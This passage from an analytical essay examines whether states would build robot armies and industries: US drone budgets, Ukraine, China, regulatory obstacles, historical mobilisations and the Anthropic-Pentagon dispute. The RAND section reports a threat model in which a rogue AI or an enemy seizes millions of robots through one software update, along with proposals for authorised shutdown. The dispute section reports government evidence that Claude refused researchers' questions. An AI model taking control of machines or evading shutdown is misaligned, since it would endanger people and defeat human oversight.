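| The Group's budget for fiscal 2026 | About $225 million | Provided |
| Small-drone purchase | $1 billion for about 340,000 drones | Awards under way |
| The Group, ordinary funds for 2027 | $1.0 billion | Backed in committee, not enacted |
| The Group, reconciliation funds for 2027 | $53.6 billion | Not enacted |
| Attack drones for Central Command | More than 1,300 | Delivered |
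| Uncrewed vessels for Central Command | Over 100 | Delivered |
| Counter-drone systems for Central Command | More than 24,000 | Delivered |
| Army launched effects | Nearly 1,500 | Delivered |

The deliveries to Central Command were part of a $782 million effort, about 1.5% of the sum the administration sought through reconciliation. Anyone who judged the American force by the headline request would overestimate what exists.

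### A command for robots

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. American combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the services, such as the Army and Navy, recruit, train and equip them. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it could buy and develop its own machines. In the spring Hegseth had proposed only a lesser command within an existing one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

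The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation first. Meanwhile, a team called Project Agincourt is testing a system in which operators and manufacturers adapt weapons together quickly. Its civilian leader, Owen West, also runs an office that Hegseth set up in July to oversee nearly all of the Pentagon's drone programmes. On 3 December the Pentagon published a memo with steps towards the command, including choosing a nominee by early January to lead it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the annual defence policy bill was doubtful.

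The command would be better evidence of lasting commitment than a one-time request for money. If it is created, a senior officer will argue every year for more robots, and soldiers will build careers on them. Hegseth is creating new job specialties for this work in each service. He also wants to remove whatever rules he can without Congress. "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," he told the Army meeting in October. A defence secretary can quickly waive the Pentagon's own buying rules, but he still needs Congress to appropriate the money.

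### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has built far more drones with much less money. It made nearly five million in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. That is about 13,700 a day, in line with Ferguson's estimate. At that rate, Ukraine takes two and a half hours to make as many drones as the number of attack drones the United States sent to Central Command in 2026, though most Ukrainian drones are smaller and have a much shorter range.

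Ukraine's drone output more than doubled in a year, from the roughly 2.2 million its government reported for 2024. Human workers achieved this with simple designs, many small workshops and large quantities of Chinese parts, while their factories were under attack.

Russia builds on a similar scale for similar reasons. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the country had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that its troops still did not have enough. Vision of Humanity estimates Russia's dead and wounded at about 1.4 million. Both governments have strong incentives to exaggerate their output, and outsiders can't easily check it, but production is almost certainly enormous given the number of drones at the front.

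Only a small part of this force seems to be autonomous in the strict sense. Pilots fly most of the short-range attack drones by video, over a radio link or a thin optical cable. Jamming breaks the radio link, so both sides have added software that can finish an attack without it. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after it loses contact. A drone that does this is an autonomous weapon if it finds a new target by itself, but not if it is finishing an attack on a target the pilot chose before the link broke.

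Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit), appears to identify targets without a human operator. Vision of Humanity reports that it does so using a commercial Nvidia chip. This account is second-hand and gives no figures for how many V2Us Russia has used or how often they hit the right target. Still, jamming gives both armies a strong practical reason to let drones make more of the targeting decisions, whatever they think of autonomy in principle.

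Ground robots have spread more slowly than drones. Ukrainian units use them mostly to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back wounded soldiers along roads that drones have made too dangerous for people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. Soldiers controlled the machines remotely. The attack showed that a small assault can succeed this way, but it took many people behind the front to run it.

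### China

China's intentions are harder to judge because it publishes no breakdown of its defence budget comparable to the American one, but it does show some of its machines in public. In 2024 state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed large uncrewed submarines, combat drones and four-legged robots that state media call wolves.

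A parade shows that a government has at least a few of the machines on display and wants rivals to know it, but not whether ordinary units have them or whether they work when jammed. The Chinese armed forces certainly operate large drones and regularly fly them near Taiwan and Japan. The evidence on armed ground robots comes mainly from exercises and displays, so it would be rash to assume that China has a large force of them.

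Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus, agrees with Ferguson that China's factories give it an advantage in robot warfare. In an article for the Royal United Services Institute, summarised by Vision of Humanity, he points out that combat robots use the same batteries, sensors and motors as civilian ones, so a country that leads in civilian robots could switch to making combat ones. He also expects China's workforce to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050, which would make robots more attractive to an army that needs recruits.

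This argument is about what China could build, and most of the evidence for it is industrial. Vision of Humanity reports that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres, which is a more direct sign of intent. But a shrinking workforce in 2050 is a weak reason to hurry now. China has not had to replace a million casualties, so it is under less pressure than Russia or Ukraine to field machines before they work well. If that changed, its large drone industry would let it move quickly.

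### Have any armies used humanoids?

No army is known to have fielded a unit of humanoid robots or used one in combat. The American start-up Foundation said in early 2026 that it had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials. In China, the robot maker UBTech won a contract in late 2025 to supply humanoids for border crossings with Vietnam. Their planned jobs, such as guiding travellers and carrying goods, are closer to airport work than to soldiering.

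Limited supply only partly explains why armies have not bought humanoid robots in large numbers. Unitree and AgiBot, the two largest Chinese makers, each sold more than 5,000 robots in 2025, so the Chinese army could have bought a few thousand if it had wanted them. But a humanoid at $100,000 costs as much as 34 of the small drones in the American programme. It is also slower than a drone, carries less than a wheeled vehicle, and can fall over. Stanford's AI Index, which Vision of Humanity cites, found that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, and battlefield tasks are usually harder.

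The absence of humanoid soldiers is weak evidence that states won't build robot forces, because drones already do much of the killing in Ukraine. Humanoids matter more for industry, since drones can't load a machine tool or wire a power station. A drone army can therefore grow very large while the factories that supply it still depend on human workers.

### Who builds and directs the machines?

The United States is planning for people to direct the machines for years. Its drone request includes $4.3 billion for operators and training, which is meant to produce planners and commanders as well as pilots, and the Army already has a warrant-officer specialty for robotics. But the number of people per machine could fall a long way. Vision of Humanity mentions a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that ratio, 25,000 operators could direct five million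 drones at once, as many as Ukraine made in 2025. Each operator would probably control far fewer drones in war, because a demonstration involves no enemy.

An army under pressure may also keep a person in the process but leave that person very little to decide. In Gaza, Israel used an AI system called Lavender that flagged about 37,000 people as potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before they approved a strike. This was not a robot force, since aircraft with human crews could carry out those strikes.

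Governments have done much less to remove people from production. The Pentagon's $350 billion request includes money to train workers for the arms industry, because planners expect to need more of them. It also includes $500 million to be shared among four uses, one of which is AI for manufacturing. The full $500 million is less than 1% of the sum for drones.

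## Could regulation stop it, as it slowed nuclear power?

The American drone request stalled over money and procedure. A robot economy would also need many permits for its mines, power stations, factories and robots. Sceptics expect governments to refuse or delay these permits, because rich countries have done so with other useful technologies.

### What the sceptics expect

People who think regulation could stop the build-out usually cite nuclear power. Reactors emit almost no carbon and cause far fewer deaths than coal, whose air pollution kills large numbers of people every year. But Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in most countries, safety rules raised the cost of reactors until they could no longer compete. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Japan shut down all of its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and has restarted only some of them. Nuclear plants now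 supply about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s.

Genetically modified crops met similar resistance. Farmers in the European Union grow only one of them commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and mostly in Spain. In 2021, regulators in the Philippines approved a rice that supplies vitamin A, but a court revoked the permits in 2024. New York and San Francisco similarly forgo a great deal of income to keep their limits on house-building.

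In *The Great Inflection?*, AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and economist Matt Clancy debate whether AI that could do most or all human work would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for a decade or more. Besiroglu opened the debate in 2023 by putting the chance at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20% because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are physical, such as the time crops take to grow, but many are rules. A builder needs planning permission and often an environmental assessment, a drug company must run clinical trials, and engineers and plumbers need licences.

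Clancy expects these delays to add up, though he doesn't claim that any one of them would prevent explosive growth. If a robot factory needed 20 permits and each had a 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all 20 arriving on time would be only 36%. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because one law can change many permits at once. The bill that Congress passed in December 2026 covers power plants, power lines and data centres together.

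Besiroglu replied that such large gains would give governments a strong incentive to remove the rules. Clancy answered that this assumes AI has already become very powerful. If small obstacles keep it from being very productive, nobody will see gains large enough to justify removing them. Clancy is probably right about ordinary commercial growth, since voters will want to see the gains first. But a government that fears a rival's robot factories may remove the rules before the gains are proven.

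Accidents could turn the public against a technology it had accepted. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, points out that nuclear growth stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that the Soviet Union grew wary after Chernobyl in 1986, although both superpowers had strong reasons to want the technology. The American case is less clear than he suggests, because utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand slowed. Neither accident stopped either country from building nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. A disaster with civilian robots might likewise not stop governments from building military ones, but it could slow them if it closed the civilian factories that made the parts.

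Leicht also expects workers to resist. American dockworkers blocked a plan to automate ports, although rival countries already had automated ports and the country as a whole would have gained. AI threatens a much larger and richer group, including many office workers. The dockworkers' success suggests that a well-organised group can sometimes block automation despite foreign competition, at least when the gains are modest. But dockworkers could threaten to shut the ports by striking, an option that people who had already lost their jobs to AI would not have.

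He also warns that AI companies have allied themselves with one American party and will suffer when the other returns to power. The Democrats' victories in November 2026 will soon test this prediction.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider limits on the largest training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courts and hospitals, and copyright rules that would deny developers their training data. They concede that such rules have become more plausible because AI now depends on large data centres, which are easier to regulate. They still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. To block it, the rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades, while AI became cheaper to train and harder to police.

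Besiroglu told Clancy that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and governments would have to watch almost everyone with a computer to control training. But this applies only to software. Steel mills will still be large enough for satellites to photograph, so a state could lose control of AI software and still be able to stop the factories.

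Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might delay the economic effects of AI. They are asking about decades, so a delay of a few years would hardly matter to their question, but it could matter a great deal to two countries racing each other. They also thank Shulman for comments, so their agreement with him is not fully independent.

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a leading country struggles to keep a valuable technology from others, but weak evidence about rules limiting its use at home, because Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

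### Shulman's reply

Shulman accepts that regulation held back nuclear power, but he thinks a robot economy would be different for three reasons. The first is that the gains would be larger. France gets most of its electricity from reactors at low cost. Countries that copied it would have had slightly cheaper power and cleaner air, but this would not have changed any country's position in the world.

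A country that permitted nuclear power also could not supply everyone else with its energy. France had no way to turn nuclear electricity into hydrogen or liquid fuel at a tenth of the price of fossil fuels and ship it around the world. Countries that restricted reactors therefore lost most of the possible benefit.

His last reason is military. No country lost the Cold War because it had built too few civilian power stations, but nuclear weapons did matter to survival, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise expect the control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of the weapons without stopping it.

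In Shulman's view, a robot economy would have some of the military appeal of nuclear weapons and far larger economic benefits than nuclear power. A single regulatory haven could capture those benefits by building at home, then in the territory of its trading partners, and later at sea and in space. Local officials would work hard to attract the investment. Voters elsewhere would see incomes in the haven rise and demand the same, and their governments would fear falling behind. AI would also reduce the burden of restrictions, because cheap AI lawyers could handle the paperwork and AI advisers could help officials rewrite the rules.

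In a note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a country which waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. How soon depends on how much industry it starts with. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Shulman's example of a haven, produces about half a per cent of world output. If it also had half a per cent of world industry, and that industry doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would need about eight years to overtake the rest of the world combined. With the slow start that Binder calculates, it would need about twelve. Larger countries would have plenty of time to copy it, invest in it or stop it.

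Genetically modified crops support only half of the haven argument. American farmers have grown them since 1996, and Brazil and Argentina followed. Europe now imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it genetically modified, to feed its animals. The permissive countries therefore captured much of the gain, even though Shulman groups these crops with nuclear power as a technology that one haven could not fully exploit. But thirty years of success abroad have not persuaded most European governments to let their farmers grow the crops. Shulman can correctly reply that the gains were too small to change anyone's mind, but then we cannot learn from these crops whether very large gains would.

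The history of nuclear weapons is also less one-sided than he suggests. He says that states without a nuclear-armed ally sought the bomb too, but neutral Sweden ran a weapons programme and gave it up, and most countries that could have built the bomb did not. This weakens the idea that military pressure forces every country to follow, but it does little to show that no country would go first.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he would happily argue over whether the chance of a regulatory slowdown is 10% or 90%, and that an agreement among the great powers could slow growth significantly. But he objects, rightly, to people who treat housing rules in a few rich cities as proof that states would give up something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

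### Could a Gulf state be the haven?

The UAE has cheap energy, open land, plenty of money and a government that can approve projects quickly. Its state-backed AI company, G42, is leading construction of a 5 GW data-centre campus with American partners. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, the first 200 MW of a 1 GW section called Stargate UAE is almost finished. But the UAE does not make the advanced chips the campus needs, and American law controls who may buy them.

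Washington and Abu Dhabi reached an agreement on chips in May 2025. It came to cover up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and most of the rest for data centres that American cloud companies would own and run (Bloomberg, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, 2025). The first approval for G42 was much smaller. The US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*), provided they met strict security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42 (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

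In the earlier illustration, 1.7 million eight-chip servers ran 51.2 million robots. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would run about 130,000 robots, and 500,000 chips would run about 1.9 million. The larger number would be a big addition to a country of about 11 million people, but the UAE would need 27 years of such deliveries to run all 51.2 million robots. (If robots need a hundred times more computing power, which is possible, 35,000 chips would run only about 1,300 of them.)

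Washington then relaxed its export rules. A rule of 14 July 2026 lets American firms export potentially large additional quantities of goods to the UAE without a licence, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Just Security calls G42's new access to American AI technology "near-unfettered". But exporters still need licences to send the best chips to anyone in the UAE except G42, its cloud division Core42 and other approved companies, as EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) explains.

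G42's exemption is also temporary, ending on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 become American companies or Washington renews it. Abu Dhabi may therefore have to give up its national champion to keep its chips. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. It could mean a new headquarters, an American parent or a change of shareholders.

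The UAE also depends on skilled foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that the country educated only about 15% of its AI specialists, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. AI that could do every job would eventually end this dependence. But the leading AI systems are American too, and their owners could refuse to supply a country that the US government wanted to stop.

Chinese companies ship almost all of the world's humanoids, so a Gulf haven would have to buy its robots from China and its chips from the United States. American officials already worry about the UAE's links with China, and they could make chip exports conditional on the UAE keeping Chinese robots out.

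War has tested the Gulf's security. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. By September, Amazon still had not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and it had run out of ways to recover some customers' data, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran has also threatened other companies, including G42. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is redesigning the 5 GW campus. One option is to spread it across the country, which would make it harder to destroy.

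EnterpriseAM found that the attacks had not broadly stopped work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects across the Gulf, though insurance costs rose sharply. A haven can evidently survive some attacks on commercial buildings, but a robot army would give its neighbours a much stronger reason to attack.

The Gulf had only a small advantage in speed before the war. Just Security reports that the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data centre, while the United States took about two years. A six-month delay caused by the war, plus modest rises in building and insurance costs, would probably make such a project less profitable than one in the United States. Permits may matter much more for mines and chemical plants than for data centres, so building in a country with lighter rules could save more time on those projects.

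A small haven can therefore help American companies escape American planning rules only as long as Washington agrees, so it can't help them escape a restriction that Washington wants to enforce. According to Just Security, the July rule could also be vulnerable to a change of leadership there.

Shulman's argument is stronger if the haven is a great power. China makes the robots, builds power stations faster than anyone else and can defend itself, although it lacks access to the best American chips. If Beijing waived its own rules, no outside supplier could easily stop its factories. Other governments would then have to decide whether to waive theirs.

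### When have governments overridden normal limits?

Governments have sometimes set aside ordinary rules and budgets to build very quickly. The figures for four well-known cases are approximate:

| Case | Output | Time | Powers used | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft | From 2,100 a year to 96,000 | 1939 to 1944 | Compulsory orders, state-funded factories, control of materials, a halt to civilian car production | German conquests, then Japan's attack |
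| Manhattan Project | Three atomic bombs | September 1942 to August 1945 | First call on materials, compulsory purchase of land, secret budgets | Fear of a German bomb |
| French nuclear programme | Nuclear power's share of electricity from 8% to 75% | 1974 to 1990 | State-owned utility, government decree, compulsory purchase of land | The oil shock of 1973 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Two authorised vaccines and 64 million doses | May 2020 to January 2021 | Advance purchases, priority contracts, protection from lawsuits, emergency authorisation | Covid-19 |

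American aircraft production doubled about every eleven months for five years, roughly the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. Human workers achieved this growth, but only for one group of products. The government took labour and materials from the rest of the economy, and military spending reached about 40% of national output.

The American build-up of military aircraft started before Pearl Harbor. Franklin Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, as German armies broke through in France. Output in 1941, when the United States was at peace for most of the year, was nine times the 1939 level. Fear of an attack was enough to start the build-up, though the government halted civilian car production only after the country entered the war. Once the threat had passed, production fell below 2,000 military aircraft in 1946.

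The Manhattan Project shows how much time normal limits can add to a project. Its engineers built the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, in about a year, while the first new Vogtle reactor took about ten. But the Vogtle reactor produces electricity and has a thick containment building to hold in radiation after an accident. The Hanford reactor produced no electricity and had no such building. Its cooling water carried radioactivity into the Columbia River, and the government is still cleaning up the site. Secrecy also helped the project, because most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. A modern government could hide the early plans for a robot force, but not thousands of factories.

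France is the closest case to a peacetime build-up, and the slowest. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months of October 1973, and the following March the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large reactor programme without a vote in parliament. A single state-owned company built standard designs in series. The programme continued despite protests, though they did stop one plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, which François Mitterrand cancelled after he became president in 1981. Nuclear power took sixteen years to reach a 75% share of the country's electricity, and a robot build-up that took that long would hardly count as an explosion.

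The United States faced the same oil shock and another in 1979. Jimmy Carter asked Congress for an Energy Mobilization Board that could speed up permits for priority projects, but the House rejected it in 1980. Congress did create a corporation to make synthetic fuel, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992. Oil prices fell, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, when production was still far below the goal. Looking only at famous successes therefore leads people to overestimate how reliably a threat produces mobilisation. The synthetic fuel programme also suggests that a build-up is easy to abandon if the danger recedes before the factories are ready.

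Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, mostly saved time without dropping safety tests. Companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The government paid them to make doses before the results were known, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. Regulators authorised the first vaccine seven months after the programme began, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Manufacturing was slower, because even with emergency powers and money, new production lines took time to get working. The original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, and companies had released about a fifth of that by the end of the month.

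In each successful case, the danger was already visible to the people who had to approve the effort. German troops were in Paris, petrol was expensive, or hospitals were full. The German bomb is a partial exception because it never existed, but Germany was already at war. A forecast of robot growth is a much weaker reason to suspend planning law than a rival's finished factories, so normal limits are likely to slow the country that builds first more than the one that builds second.

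### Rules for the robots themselves

Governments could also regulate what robots are able to do. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) studied this for the American research organisation RAND in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They worry that an enemy or a rogue AI could take over millions of civilian robots at once, perhaps through a single software update. They think the most dangerous robot would combine free movement, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI.

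Their possible rules include:

- a ban on AGI in the software that controls mobile robots, which would use narrower AI instead
- limits on speed, strength and range of motion
- software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station
- a secure way for authorised people to take control or shut the robot down safely

They would ban armed robots with AGI from all civilian uses. They suggest a possible ban on fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. But they find few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities everywhere without economic harm. They prefer rules that depend on the setting, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could be allowed in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre.

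Some of these rules would hardly slow an industrial explosion. Vermeer and colleagues want robots to be specialised, because a machine with one job can do less damage if someone hijacks it. But Davidson and Hadshar expect a self-copying industry to use many specialised machines anyway. AGI could still plan the work from a data centre and design the narrower AI that controls each machine, which the RAND proposal would permit with human approval. A ban on fully automated supply chains would slow growth much more, particularly if it covered explosives, fuels and industrial chemicals.

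Enforcement would be difficult. Vermeer and colleagues expect some builders to ignore a ban and others to obey its wording while defeating its purpose, and they doubt that inspections could keep up with so many machines. The number of machines alone might not make inspection impossible, since Britain already tests around 30 million cars a year. But hidden abilities in a robot's software are much harder to find than faulty brakes, which a mechanic can check for in minutes. Licensing the factories that make robots would be easier, because there are far fewer factories than robots and they cannot move.

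Regulators would also have to act early. Vermeer and colleagues argue that designs and standards are still easy to change, but will be much harder to change once millions of robots are in use. Yet they also want the United States to protect its robot makers and stop China from dominating the industry. A government that follows both pieces of advice will face constant pressure to relax any rule that gives Chinese firms an advantage.

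The proposals would do least to stop a robot force. The study by Vermeer and colleagues excludes armies that a hostile state builds for itself, and the ban it proposes on armed robots with AGI would still allow military use. A government could therefore ban such machines from homes and factories and still order a million of them for its army.

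## Who inside a state could refuse?

A government that ordered a million military robots would need legislators to fund them, companies to design and build them, and officers to take them into service. Any of these people or companies could refuse. Whether a refusal blocked the build-up or only delayed it would depend mostly on how easily the government could replace whoever refused.

| Who | How they can delay or block a build-up | How a government can get round them |
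|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Withhold money, legal powers or approval of senior appointments | Move money between programmes, or declare an emergency |
| Courts | Suspend or overturn orders | Appeal, or rely on a different law |
| Officers | Withhold signatures on safety and legal reviews, or disobey | Dismiss them and promote others |
| Soldiers | Refuse to deploy, fire or re-enlist | Send another unit |
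| Weapons makers | Decline contracts or deliver late | Pay a competitor, or compel them to put military orders first |
| AI companies | Forbid some uses, or train models to refuse them | Switch supplier |
| Workers | Strike or resign | Hire others, or automate the job |
| Voters | Elect different leaders | Act before the next election |

Legislators are the hardest to replace, and without their approval the Pentagon could not get the $53.6 billion it wanted for drones. Congress has less control over how the armed forces organise their robots. The president can create the planned Autonomous Warfare Command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). But the Senate could refuse to confirm the commander, and the command may need new legislation for its budget and purchasing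 authority.

Workers are easier to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and other companies took over the work.

Soldiers can block an operation if enough of them refuse at once. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out. The troops did not, the lawmakers voted against martial law, and it ended after about six hours. A lone refusal achieves much less. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. His superiors arrested him, and his army went in under other officers.

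### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get its operator's input before continuing.

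The directive gives a few senior officials two chances to refuse an autonomous weapon. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If engineers substantially change its algorithms or targets, it must go through both approvals again.

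Many weapons are exempt from this review. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attacks, if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The directive does not apply to unarmed robots, so it would not slow the factories and supply vehicles that support a robot force.

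The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized when the Pentagon reissued the directive. The same official signed the directive, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has ever stopped one. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this could be because no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or because officials had granted waivers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, suggests that the review was so demanding that nobody in the department had tried to pass it. If so, the review may have discouraged some weapons without anyone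 formally refusing them.

The 2023 directive was still being debated in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Other Pentagon documents had already moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, AI will start actions while people monitor it, and fast wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, because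 the doctrine's chapter on autonomy concerns the future.

Leaders can also make refusal harder without changing who has the right to refuse. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. These rules are sensible for shooting down drones that threaten a base. But if the Pentagon applied them to autonomous weapons, an official with doubts would have to defend them quickly and in writing, while one who approved would have much less to explain.

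### The dispute with Anthropic

AI companies can refuse by setting conditions on how customers use their products, which arms makers rarely do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

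In late February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant broader access or lose the contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*. Anthropic kept to its two conditions, and the Pentagon rejected them on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is too strong, because a military might refuse to let a supplier set its rules even if it had no plans to break them. The Pentagon did, however, turn down an easy chance to commit itself to those conditions.

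On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws. The company challenged him in two courts, with opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal court in California overturned the designation under one law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
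- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the judges did not require hostile intent. They concluded that the designation resulted from a refused contract term and had no connection with Anthropic's public statements.

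National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the appeals court's ruling could let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

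Anthropic has challenged the ruling, which still stood in mid-November. Contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. Briefly's news summary *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No. 1 on app stores* reports that OpenAI signed a less restrictive contract. A supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" lets the government set the limits. No general American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own directive on them.

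Anthropic's refusal therefore caused a delay at most. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, to end all its work with the company. Seven months is a long time in a software race, but short compared with the time it takes to build a chip plant. A joint refusal by every leading developer would be a much bigger obstacle, though each would be tempted to take the contracts the others refused.

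### Would the public object?

Polls suggest that many Americans agree with Anthropic's position on weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults in February 2026. Of those polled, 53% said that companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The paper also reports that 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% each of Democrats and Republicans. Change Research found in March that nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

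These opinions put little pressure on politicians, because few people seem to hold them strongly. According to ITIF, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute two days before the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Among Republicans who knew of it, 44% thought the Pentagon's position was necessary for national security and 39% called it overreach. Republican politicians, who were the most able to restrain a Republican president, therefore had little to gain from trying.

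Public opinion on autonomous weapons also shifts when a rival develops them first. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. An arms race would create that condition, so public opposition would be weakest when a government most wanted to build them.

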